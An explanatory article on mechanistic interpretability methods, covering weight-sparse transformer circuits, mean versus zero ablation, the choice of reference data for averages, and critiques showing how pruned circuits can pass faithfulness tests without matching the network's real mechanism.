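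This figure counts connections, not nodes, and is a geometric mean over the tasks. A connection is a nonzero weight between two kept nodes. If a dense model's circuit contains ten reads from the residual stream and ten neurons that use them, it has 100 connections, because practically none of the weights are zero. A sparse model could keep the same number of nodes with far fewer connections, so part of the sixteenfold difference may follow directly from how Gao and colleagues trained the model. Fewer connections still make a circuit simpler to explain in full, but the figure doesn't mean that the sparse model needs a sixteenth of the nodes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a critique that counts nodes and uses zero ablation, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks and mixed results on the third. However, it also argues that the search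 can find circuits that the model doesn't really use.

The comparison is also valid only if the search works equally well on both kinds of model. If the search more often misses the best circuit in a dense model, the gap will look too large. Tuning the settings separately for each model reduces this risk.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a worse language model when the total number of weights, including zeros, stayed the same. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both.

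### The string-closing circuit

The average circuit is still large. In their comparison of sparse models, Gao and colleagues plot average sizes of very roughly 500 to 4,000 connections, depending on the model. The string-closing circuit, the only one they explain completely, is exceptionally simple. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and they removed leftover nodes from it by hand.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the public announcement, describes how it works in four steps:

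1. The model represents an opening single quotation mark in one entry of the residual stream and an opening double mark in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these entries into two new signals. One is positive at either kind of mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. The attention head in layer 10 uses the signal for any mark as its key and the signal for the type as its value, and copies the type to the last token.
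4. A positive result raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises that of the single mark.

Gao and colleagues also looked at the pretraining data, where the node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The search used only prompts from the task, so choosing nodes that happen to work on those prompts couldn't have produced this pattern. However, the researchers picked this node as a particularly clear example, and they say that not all nodes keep one meaning across the pretraining data.

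The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope this means someone could find such a circuit by following connections, without data from the task.

When Gao and colleagues knocked out their circuits, the task loss rose sharply. It rose slightly more for larger circuits, which they had found using lower target losses. This is good evidence that the model normally uses at least some of the nodes in each circuit. It doesn't show that every node matters, since losing one essential node is enough to ruin performance. For the string-closing task, OpenAI's announcement claims that the model fails without the circuit's few connections. Knocking out nodes is a less precise test than removing those connections, because freezing a node also cuts off whatever it sends along connections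 outside the circuit.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Keep-only and knock-out scores both measure performance on the kind of prompt used in the search. Gao and colleagues could check the bracket-counting circuit in a different way, by using their account of it to predict mistakes on new prompts.

In this task, the model has to close a list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. By their account, a layer 2 head with a query of almost zero averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. A layer 4 head then writes a signal in favour of `]]` if this average exceeds a threshold set by the head's attention sink.

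This should fail on long nested lists and on flat lists that follow a comment with a stray opening bracket. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. If a stray bracket in a comment brings the count for a flat list to two in 12 tokens, the average is 0.17, so the model should wrongly close the list with two brackets.

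Gao and colleagues observed both mistakes. The mistake on long lists occurred in the unpruned model, so it isn't just a side effect of freezing nodes. The activation of the residual-stream entry that carries the average fell as the list grew longer, and the model's errors tracked that activation.

This is stronger evidence than a high score, because the search never selected the circuit for making these mistakes. The long lists alone would be less convincing, because Gao and colleagues report that they also fool dense models of similar ability. Those models may compute the same kind of average, but small models could also struggle with long lists for an unrelated reason. The stray bracket's effect is a more specific prediction, since few other accounts would lead us to expect a comment to change how the model closes a list.

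Their account is still incomplete. It covers 6 channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, with another 1,217 connections.

An algorithm that can only keep or freeze nodes can't do some of this simplification. The model writes the depth signal to the same entry of the residual stream in layer 2 and again in layer 3. When Gao and colleagues replaced the layer 3 signal with a linear function of the layer 2 signal, the pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 signal to zero. Because the second signal is largely a copy of the first, they removed it from the circuit and strengthened the first to compensate. A search that can't rescale nodes may have to keep both, so the smallest sufficient set also depends on which operations the researcher allows.

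The third circuit Gao and colleagues interpreted tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that copy and retrieves the type. This mechanism uses seven channels in two heads, but they call the circuit only partially interpretable.

### What the sparse models can't do yet

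The search often keeps nodes that make almost no difference, so the set it finds isn't the true minimum. Gao and colleagues had to remove these nodes by hand to get clean circuits. They would prefer to search over connections directly, but chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

A bigger obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the H100, a common AI chip, the units built for dense blocks provide about 16 times as much computing power as all the others combined. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones, even on special hardware. They also say it remains difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights,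 which is very few by current standards.

One possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply, although the prompt contained a double one. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The experiments tested only two hand-picked nodes in a four-layer model, so they show that the idea can work, but not how often.

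Even the sparse models remain mostly unexplained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated test that doesn't depend on hand-written tasks or pruning. A language model writes a short account of when a particular weight matters, then checks it on new data. The test found acceptable accounts for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

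### Small sets of neurons in an ordinary model

Arora and colleagues question whether small circuits require special training. In January 2026, they reported small circuits of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, for four kinds of subject–verb agreement. For example, the prompt "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" rather than "do". Its paired prompt replaces "athlete" with "athletes", which makes "do" the correct answer.

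For each task, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts instead of learning a mask. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs. They used mean ablation in both keep-only and knock-out tests.

At first they used *integrated gradients*, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner prompt to its value on the original and averages the gradient over those steps. This takes several backward passes (ten in their experiments) and can be noisy in deep models.

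They got better results with *RelP*, which needs one backward pass. For each prompt, it treats the attention weights, the divisor in the normalisation, and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. This makes the network almost linear, so a neuron's activation times its slope is a better estimate of its contribution. But each MLP neuron in Llama still multiplies two signals that both depend on its input, which makes the estimate there twice as large as it should be. For example, if the output is the square of the input, an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The slope at that point is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18. RelP therefore halves the slope at each such product. The approximation affects only the scores, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

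On average over the four tasks, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores in both tests, although Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits built from the features of *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts.

We can't compare the 200 directly with the 12 nodes of the string-closing circuit. When only MLP neurons are tested, the attention heads presumably run as usual. In the athlete example, the subject's grammatical number has to get past "managers" to the end of the prompt, and the heads can carry it there without adding to the count. Gao and colleagues' masks cover queries, keys and values, so their circuits have to include the nodes that do this.

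The contrast is greater for connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections, but had to keep about 100,000 to get a faithfulness score above 80%. A circuit in a dense model can therefore have few neurons but far too many connections to read one by one. Gao and colleagues wanted to solve this problem by making the weights sparse.

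Arora and colleagues interpreted part of a larger circuit. They found 257 high-scoring neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, with roles such as "Texas" or "say a capital". When they strengthened, weakened or reversed one group at a time, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

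For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state's name. These experiments show that the neurons influence the answer in the expected way, but they don't test whether the 23 neurons are sufficient for it. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

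## Which data should the average be taken over?

A frozen node's average depends on the reference dataset, the set of inputs used to compute it. Freezing removes only what varies across that dataset, so the kept nodes can still use whatever is constant in it. The choice of dataset therefore determines how much of a task the circuit has to do itself.

Researchers often compute several averages for one node, such as one for each token position or each sentence template. Write $g$ for the group that an input or position belongs to. The variance of the node's activation $x$ then splits into two parts:

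$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid g)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid g]\right)$$

Freezing the node at its group averages removes the variation within groups and leaves the variation between them. Suppose a node takes the values 1 and 3 in one group and 7 and 9 in another. Its total variance is 10. The group averages are 2 and 8, so freezing removes a variance of 1 and leaves 9. The remaining variation is harmless if the group is unrelated to the answer. But if the answer differs between the groups, the frozen node still carries information about it. If every input is its own group, freezing removes no variation.

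### Four averages for one sentence

The table compares four ways to average the activations of the heads outside the circuit, again using the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Average over | What the frozen heads still pass on | What the kept heads must work out |
|---|---|---|
| General text, all positions together | What is typical of any text | That a name comes next, that one name has occurred twice, and which name is left |
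| The task's own two-name sentences, by position | That a name comes next and that one name has occurred twice | Which name is left |
| Three-name sentences, by position | That a name comes next | That one name has occurred twice, and which name is left |
| Three-name sentences, all positions together | What is typical of such sentences, but not what belongs at each position | All of the above, and the role of each position |

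Gao and colleagues use the first kind of average, taken over their models' pretraining data. An average over general text brings back the constant term in the squared-error formula. Suppose a node averages 10 on indirect-object sentences, with a variance of 1, but only 2 on general text. The mean squared error is 1 if we freeze it at 10 and 1 + 64 = 65 if we freeze it at 2. The extra 64 comes from the difference between these sentences and general text, so it reflects real information, unlike the damage from an arbitrary zero. For a circuit to pass, its own nodes must detect what kind of sentence the input is. The disadvantage is that the kept nodes receive values that may be very unusual for the task.

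The task's own sentences are the most convenient reference data, but here their average contains part of the answer. The heads that Wang and colleagues found to detect the repetition write the position of the first "John". If every sentence in a group has the names in the same order as the example, the repeated name is always the second of the first two, so the averaged signal is correct for every sentence. A circuit could therefore pass without these heads. Averaging over an equal mix of both orders would remove the information about which name is repeated, but would still show that there is a repetition. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes both, because no name occurs twice in them.

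The choice of data doesn't always change which mechanism a researcher finds. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models detect repeated stretches of sequence, and compares four ways of altering a sequence to get replacement values. It also tests circuits found with one kind of alteration using the others, and concludes that the choice affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the underlying mechanism. All four methods altered the same sequences, so we can't infer from this result how a much broader reference dataset would compare.

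### Re-testing the indirect-object circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%, with different versions of the keep-only test. The score changed a good deal, although the circuit stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by freezing nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the scores were much higher. At the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. This concerned them because this version of the test best matches the original claim. The isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so it must be missing something that normally weakens the preference.

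Miller and colleagues don't explain the increase, but ablating connections removes any links outside the circuit between kept heads, while ablating nodes leaves those links intact. If that is the only difference, the net effect of those links must have been to reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

Miller and colleagues got a consistently lower score when they ablated at all token positions, without distinguishing the positions that the circuit specifies. Each head then presumably counts as inside or outside the circuit at every position, so the kept heads also run at positions where Wang and colleagues had ablated them, and their activity there would lower the score. For a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a small four-layer model, however, Miller and colleagues got low scores when they did distinguish positions, which suggests that its heads matter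 at positions missing from the published circuit.

Resampling from the three-name sentences gave lower scores than averaging over 100 of them. The difference was statistically clear when they froze nodes (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated connections. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. These two results probably have the same cause. If we replace a node's activation with an average over $n$ other inputs, and a later unit reads it through a weight $w$, the expected squared error is

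$$w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With $n = 1$, this is resampling, and the factor is 2. It falls to 1.14 for the roughly seven sentences per template that Wang and colleagues used, and to 1.01 for 100 sentences. An average over a few inputs is therefore partway between resampling and true mean ablation.

But squared error can't be the whole explanation, because the score uses the average logit difference. If everything after the frozen heads were linear, errors in both directions would cancel, and $n$ would make no difference on average. The effect must therefore come from a nonlinear step, possibly normalisation. An average of many different vectors tends to be shorter than a single one, so averaging makes the residual stream smaller. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which makes the kept heads' signals stronger.

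The score also depends on the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first and then divided. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided for each prompt first and then averaged the ratios. Three invented prompts show how this can happen:

| | Full network | Kept set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Prompt 2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 77% |
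| Prompt 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 3.33 | 2.83 | 220% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.83/3.33, or 85%, while averaging the ratios gives 220%. Dividing the averages weights each prompt in proportion to the full network's logit difference, so the third prompt has little effect on the score, whereas averaging the ratios weights all three equally. Averaging the ratios gives a higher score only if the ratios tend to be higher where the full network's logit difference is smaller.

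Small logit differences in the full network can also explain some of the extreme scores for individual prompts, which reached tens of thousands of percent. If the full network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the ratio is 30,000%. But small logit differences don't explain all of the variation. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme values have little effect on that range. Scores were also systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

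Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The errors cancel again, because the circuit is much too strong on some prompts and too weak or wrong on others. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### Choosing between two circuits

A score that changes with the procedure could still be useful if it always ranked better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on several published circuits, including the one for indirect objects. They made same-size variants of each circuit by swapping some of its connections for others. They called a circuit better if it gave the intact model's answer more often on new prompts, then checked whether the better circuit also scored better on a faithfulness measure based on KL divergence.

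One test on the indirect-object task compared the published circuit with altered copies of it. The worse circuit got the better score in 33.9% of pairs when the ablation used averages over a separate set of 100 prompts, compared with 4.4% with resampling and 3.9% with zeros. In the pairs that the averages ranked wrongly, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers an average of 6.6 percentage points less often than the other one.

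This doesn't mean that averages are generally worse than zeros. When the task was to complete a year with a later one, averages led to the wrong choice in 1.7% of pairs, and zeros did in 55.6%. The comparison also favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

They argue that the replacement values change the conditions in which the kept nodes work, and that this disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices made by circuits that search algorithms had found, and restored some of the connections outside those circuits to their values in the intact model's run on the same prompt. This reversed the choice in 96 cases, including 23 of the 25 that involved averages. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

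The experiment shows that a few frozen values can determine which circuit performs better. It is weaker evidence about why, because the restored values also contain information about the current prompt. They may have made the activations around the kept nodes more normal, or they may have supplied part of the answer.

### When the averages contain the answer

The clearest case of frozen values supplying an answer comes from a model of the fruit fly's visual system. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies flyvis, a network of about 45,000 simulated neurons wired according to a map of the fly's brain. The neurons belong to 64 cell types, and 604 kinds of connection link one type to another. Dhawan kept or ablated each kind of connection as a unit. A trained decoder estimates the direction of motion from the activity of about half of the cell types.

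The test used eight short clips of striped patterns drifting forward or backward in four directions. A set of connections reproduced a clip if, with all other connections ablated, the decoded direction was within 45° of the full model's, the strength was between half and twice the full model's, and overall activity stayed within bounds. A set passed if it reproduced at least six clips. A greedy search built sets by adding one connection at a time.

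In one version, Dhawan replaced the current through each ablated connection with its average over time on the same clip. The search found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder's inputs. The other 13 could not carry information from the clip to the decoder, so the decoder must have received that information from the averaged currents.

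Suppose the current through a connection varies between 2 and 4 while the stripes move to the right, and between 0 and 2 while they move to the left. Averaging each clip over time gives 3 for rightward motion and 1 for leftward motion. This removes the variation within each clip, but the direction can still be read from the fixed current. In the variance formula, each clip is its own group, and direction is what differs between groups. Averaging over both clips would instead fix the current at 2 for either direction, which removes the information about direction. Losing the variation over time probably mattered little to the score, because Dhawan also averaged the decoder's output over time.

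When the removed connections were set to zero instead of their averages, no greedy set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten models tested. When Dhawan kept the connections whose individual removal had the largest effects, the median set needed 320 of the 604 connections to pass. The right size for a circuit may be well below 320, because zeroing also removes constants that the network needs, and a greedy search can miss combinations of connections that only work together. The missing paths are better evidence of leakage than the difference in size, because they don't depend on how well the search worked.

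To measure the effect of ablating a single connection, Dhawan therefore used averages over six other clips. The tested clips all moved at 0°, and the other six moved at 90°, 180° or 270°. This removes the direct leak, though an average over only those three directions may still be biased away from 0°.

Leakage had a smaller effect on these single-connection tests. For the main behaviour, about 16 of the 20 connections ranked most important using same-clip averages were also in the top 20 using averages over other clips. The smaller effect makes sense because a test that freezes one connection can leak only through that connection, while a keep-only test can leak through nearly 600.

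But even in the single-connection tests, leakage led to a false conclusion. Two gradient-based methods for ranking connections seemed to miss inhibitory connections especially often. These made up 56% and 63% of the important connections they missed. When Dhawan used averages over other clips both to measure the effects and to adapt the ranking methods, the figures fell to 44% and 50%. Inhibitory connections made up 43–46% of all the important ones, so the methods no longer showed a detectable bias.

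### Averaging over separate problems

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes a more careful procedure for language models. The researchers gave Llama models the same arithmetic problems as equations, Python code and word problems. They fixed the neurons outside the circuit at their average activations over a large set of number pairs that didn't appear in the evaluation.

Separating the test input from the reference dataset matters most when the dataset is small. If the test input is one of the $n$ inputs in the average, the factor in the squared-error formula becomes $1 - 1/n$ instead of $1 + 1/n$. With seven inputs, the error is 0.86 times the variance if the test input is included and 1.14 times if it isn't. If the test input is the only input in the average, the error is 0 because the node is fixed at its current value. With thousands of inputs, the difference almost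 disappears, but features that all the inputs share remain in the average whether or not the test input is included.

The researchers also averaged each token position separately. They counted positions back from the final token, where the model gives its answer, because the three formats have different lengths. If an equation has 4 tokens and a word problem has 20, this lines up their final tokens, whereas counting from the start would line up the equation's final token with the problem's fourth. Earlier positions probably match less well, since one format may have a number where another has an ordinary word.

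Averaging the activations at each position across arithmetic problems removes the particular numbers in a problem, and therefore the answer. It preserves what the problems have in common at that position, such as the fact that a number comes next. With a separate average for each operation, the frozen neurons would also indicate whether to add or subtract.

In Llama 3 8B, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought the score for addition and subtraction close to the full model's. Random sets of the same size scored lower in every format and operation. Frozen neurons help every set of the same size by nearly the same amount, so if leakage through their averages were responsible for the high scores, the random sets should have scored well too.

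### Three checks

The most direct way to check whether the averages contain the answer is to score the network with every node frozen. If the output still tracks the correct answer across inputs, they do. In the fly model, this check should have revealed the problem with same-clip averages, since adding four or five connections with no path to the decoder was often enough to pass.

Researchers should report the fully frozen score separately, even if, like Arora and colleagues, they use a faithfulness formula that already subtracts it. After the subtraction, a reader can't tell whether the frozen network scored at chance or already did most of the task.

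The score with the whole model frozen is also the baseline for judging a circuit. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With the whole model frozen at its averages, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they replaced all the averages with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values favored the wrong sport. A circuit that scored 33% would therefore be no better than the baseline in the first test, but would have partly counteracted the misleading values in the second.

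A second check is whether the kept nodes form a path to the output from the part of the input that determines the answer. This check needs no extra runs of the network, and it would have ruled out 13 of Dhawan's 16 sets. It is less useful for ordinary transformers, where almost any attention head can read from the input and write to the output through the residual stream. There, the path should at least start at the right tokens. In the indirect-object task, for example, the kept nodes have to carry information from the names to the last position. Gao and colleagues' sparse models have far fewer connections, so the check is more likely to reveal a missing path.

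Finally, researchers should say exactly which data they averaged over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this information in a single phrase. It first uses zero ablation, then repeats the main experiments with each component's average over "the corrupted inputs of the target task", meaning prompts altered to change or remove the answer. A full description would also give the number of inputs, say whether any of them appear in the test, and list every feature that has its own average, such as position, template or clip. Readers could then check whether the right answer depends on one of those features.

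## Can a kept set pass the test without being the mechanism the network uses?

A kept set can pass because freezing the rest of the network creates an ability that the intact network doesn't have. This is a different problem from leakage through the averages, because the frozen values needn't contain any information about the answer. Searching for the smallest set with a low loss makes the problem worse, because the search favours sets that pass this way when they exist.

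### Removing a cancellation

Suppose the right answer to each question is $s$, which is 1 or −1 equally often. Node A computes $s$, node B computes $-s$, and the network outputs their sum. Both nodes have a mean of 0.

| Frozen at the mean | A | B | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $s$ | $-s$ | 0 | 50% (a guess) |
| B | $s$ | 0 | $s$ | 100% |
| A | 0 | $-s$ | $-s$ | 0% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% (a guess) |

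In the full network, A and B cancel, so accuracy is at chance, 50%. Freezing B at its average activation removes the cancellation, and the network then answers every question correctly using A. A also passes the knock-out test, since freezing it lowers accuracy from 50% to 0%.

Checking whether the intact network can do the task would reveal the problem, but a milder version is harder to spot. Suppose B computes $-0.8s$ and the output is a logit difference. The intact network outputs $0.2s$, which always favors the correct answer, but only weakly. Keeping A alone gives $s$, and the task loss falls from 0.60 to 0.31. A researcher who looked only at the loss would conclude that the network doesn't need B, although B cancels four fifths of A's signal.

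Resampling wouldn't reliably expose the problem in the original example either. If B takes its value from another question chosen at random, it cancels A half the time and doubles A's signal the other half. Accuracy is then 75%, well above the intact network's 50%.

In a large network, a search has many more opportunities to find a set that passes the test without being the mechanism the network uses. Suppose 1,000 nodes each add a little to the difference between two logits. When the name in the prompt changes from a man's to a woman's, each node's contribution changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Across the whole network, these changes typically add up to about 3 or −3, depending on chance. The 30 largest positive changes add up to about 6.8.

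If we keep only those 30 nodes and set the midpoint correctly, the logit difference favours the right answer by 3.4 for both kinds of name, giving a loss of 0.03. The 30 nodes with the largest negative changes would do equally well if we swapped the two answers. The two sets can't both be the network's way of choosing an answer. Gao and colleagues expected unnatural values to hurt performance more often than they help. They may well be right about 30 nodes chosen at random, but searching selects the exceptions.

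### Masks on untrained networks

A mask alone can raise an untrained network's accuracy well above chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to image classifiers with random weights and left the weights unchanged. The masked networks reached 86% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 41% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), compared with about 10% for guessing on either.

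*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) introduced edge-popup, an algorithm that searches for such masks. As the random networks became wider and deeper, the accuracy of the best part it found approached that of a network with learned weights.

The effect also appears in translation, not just in images. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to the same random weights. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two standard benchmarks in BLEU, which compares the output with human translations. With word vectors taken from a trained model, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, which is 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers.

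A network with random weights has no mechanism for recognizing digits or translating German. All the information about the task came from the data used to choose the mask, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking behaves like training. Learning a mask can therefore make a network able to do a task without changing its weights.

There are far fewer ways to choose a small circuit than to mask all the weights of a network, but there may still be enough to find a circuit that passes the test without being the mechanism the network uses. There are about $2^{291}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, while a task that only requires sorting ten names into two groups has at most $2^{10}$ possible answer keys. These counts don't prove that choosing the right 30 nodes can produce any answer key, but they mean that a circuit's small size alone doesn't rule out the problem.

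### The 2026 critique of weight-sparse circuits

The results on random networks partly motivated *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong that appeared by February 2026. Its author, working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, replicated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and examined whether the circuits matched what the models really do.

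The replication used three sparse models and a dense one, each with two layers and trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. There were three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The names came from a list of five male and five female names.
- **Simplified indirect object:** continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name.
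- **Question marks:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The author found four signs that circuits from this search can be wrong, although they looked sensible. One sensible-looking circuit, for the indirect-object task, has some nodes that detect the gender of names and an attention head that gives most weight to the start of the prompt. The first name therefore has the most influence, and the circuit suppresses the pronoun that doesn't match it.

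The author turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There is no reason for the intact model to continue a story this way. A circuit of about 30 nodes still reached a loss below 0.05, corresponding to an accuracy above 95%. Because the loss covered the whole vocabulary, the circuit had to give the target word nearly all the probability, not just more than the other word.

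The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The author finds this somewhat reassuring, since the real task was at least easier than the nonsense one. Some of the 30 nodes may also be serving their normal function, because the model needs to identify the gender of names. But a link from gender to "is" and "when" can't have been useful to the model. Without the nonsense task for comparison, a researcher wouldn't know whether a 30-node circuit for a real task was impressive or something the search could produce for almost any pair of words.

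In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. This head attends strongly from the last token to the name in the intact model, but attends equally to every token in the circuit because the search kept none of its query or key nodes. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging over every token therefore passes a weak signal about the name, and little else, to the last token.

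Suppose the prompt has ten tokens and the intact head gives the name a weight of 0.9. Equal attention gives the name a weight of 0.1, so the signal is nine times weaker. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the model finds the name, which is a large part of what the model does.

This failure would occur under mean ablation as well as when nodes are frozen at zero, because constant keys produce equal attention, at least in a head without position-dependent rotation. But equal attention is sometimes part of the intact model rather than an artefact of ablation, as in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting head, which averages over all tokens.

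A node can do a job in the circuit that it can't do in the intact model. In an indirect-object circuit, one node was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it suppressed "him" accordingly. In the intact model, that node's activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name at all. Similarly, a node in a question-mark circuit distinguished questions from other sentences only after pruning. We'd expect this if the node normally received two signals that cancelled and the search had fixed the source of one at its average activation.

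A third example is less clear. In the circuit, one node was negative on female names and near zero on other words, while in the intact model it was positive on male names and near zero on other words. Its value is higher for male names than for female names in both, so the node may still distinguish gender in the same way but have lost a contribution that all names normally produce.

**Wrong answers on new prompts.** The search on the indirect-object task used prompts that named one male and one female character. Two rules give the right pronoun on all of these prompts, matching the gender of the first name or using the opposite gender to the second. When both characters have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right pronoun.

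The intact model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time for names of opposite genders and 81% for names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. The author then ran the search 100 times with different random starting values and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits used only the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

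The wrong rule may partly reflect how the model works. Suppose the model adds up evidence from both names in its logits. If we treat each average as if it came from a single prompt, 89% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.09 and 81% to 1.45. The first name would then contribute 1.77 and the second 0.32. On this rough estimate, a search could isolate a real but minor influence and make it look like the whole mechanism.

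These 100 runs differed only by chance. They all used the best settings from a separate tuning sweep, and the author warns that this makes them less independent than they seem. Even so, repeating a search and comparing the results on new kinds of prompts can easily show that the search prompts don't determine a unique circuit.

Keeping only the run with the best faithfulness score can mean discarding a better circuit that the search has already found. Geng and colleagues collected 1,680 outputs from four automatic search methods on fourteen tasks, then compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The circuit with the better score sometimes did worse on new prompts.

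The critique is stronger evidence against the pruning algorithm than against weight-sparse training, and its author says it shows only that the algorithm is flawed. It also doesn't show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Gao and colleagues used larger models, and they used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made, which would be unlikely to work if the circuit were an artifact of the pruning.

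### Would the mean have done better than zero?

Another reason for caution in applying the critique to Gao and colleagues' circuits is that they froze nodes at their means, while the critique mostly used zero ablation. The author had switched to zero ablation early because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss in all but one comparison, usually by a large margin. In hindsight, the author thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones, with about 100 nodes instead of 10 for the pronoun task.

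That would be a large circuit for choosing between "he" and "she". The author does not report repeating the four tests with mean ablation, so it is not yet known whether this circuit would be more accurate. In a comment under the post, another researcher was surprised by the comparison, because mean ablation had generally produced smaller circuits in their own experiments.

The comment fits the expected effect of the constants alone, because under zero ablation the circuit has to supply them itself. One of the critique's pronoun circuits does contain MLP nodes with no working inputs, which act purely as biases. If zero ablation still gave smaller circuits, something else must have made the task easier, and normalisation is one possible cause.

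### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Freezing most of a network usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation makes the kept signals stronger. In the critique's measurements, the stream after the last layer was smaller in the pruned model.

Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.2 in favour of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the size of the stream is 5. After normalisation, the signal is 10/5 = 2. A circuit with only 5 of these nodes writes a total of 1. If the size of the stream stayed at 5, the signal would be 0.2. But if freezing everything else reduces the size to 0.5, the signal is 2 again. The circuit then matches the full network's signal while writing a tenth as much in favour of the right answer, so the other 45 nodes seem unnecessary.

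Setting nodes to zero can shrink the residual stream more than fixing them at their means, because the means contribute to its size. This could help explain why zero ablation gave smaller circuits in the critique, but the author didn't test it.

To stop the amplification, the author ran the intact model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers normalisation divided by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then give a signal of only 0.2, and the search would have to keep far more of the 50. The circuits did become much larger at the same loss.

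Freezing the scale helped circuits generalise to same-gender prompts in the sparse model with a stream of 3,072 entries. In the one with 1,024 entries, it made them generalise worse, which surprised the author. The difference might be due to lucky settings for one model and unlucky ones for the other. The author still thinks freezing the scale is right in principle, but says it doesn't fully solve the problem.

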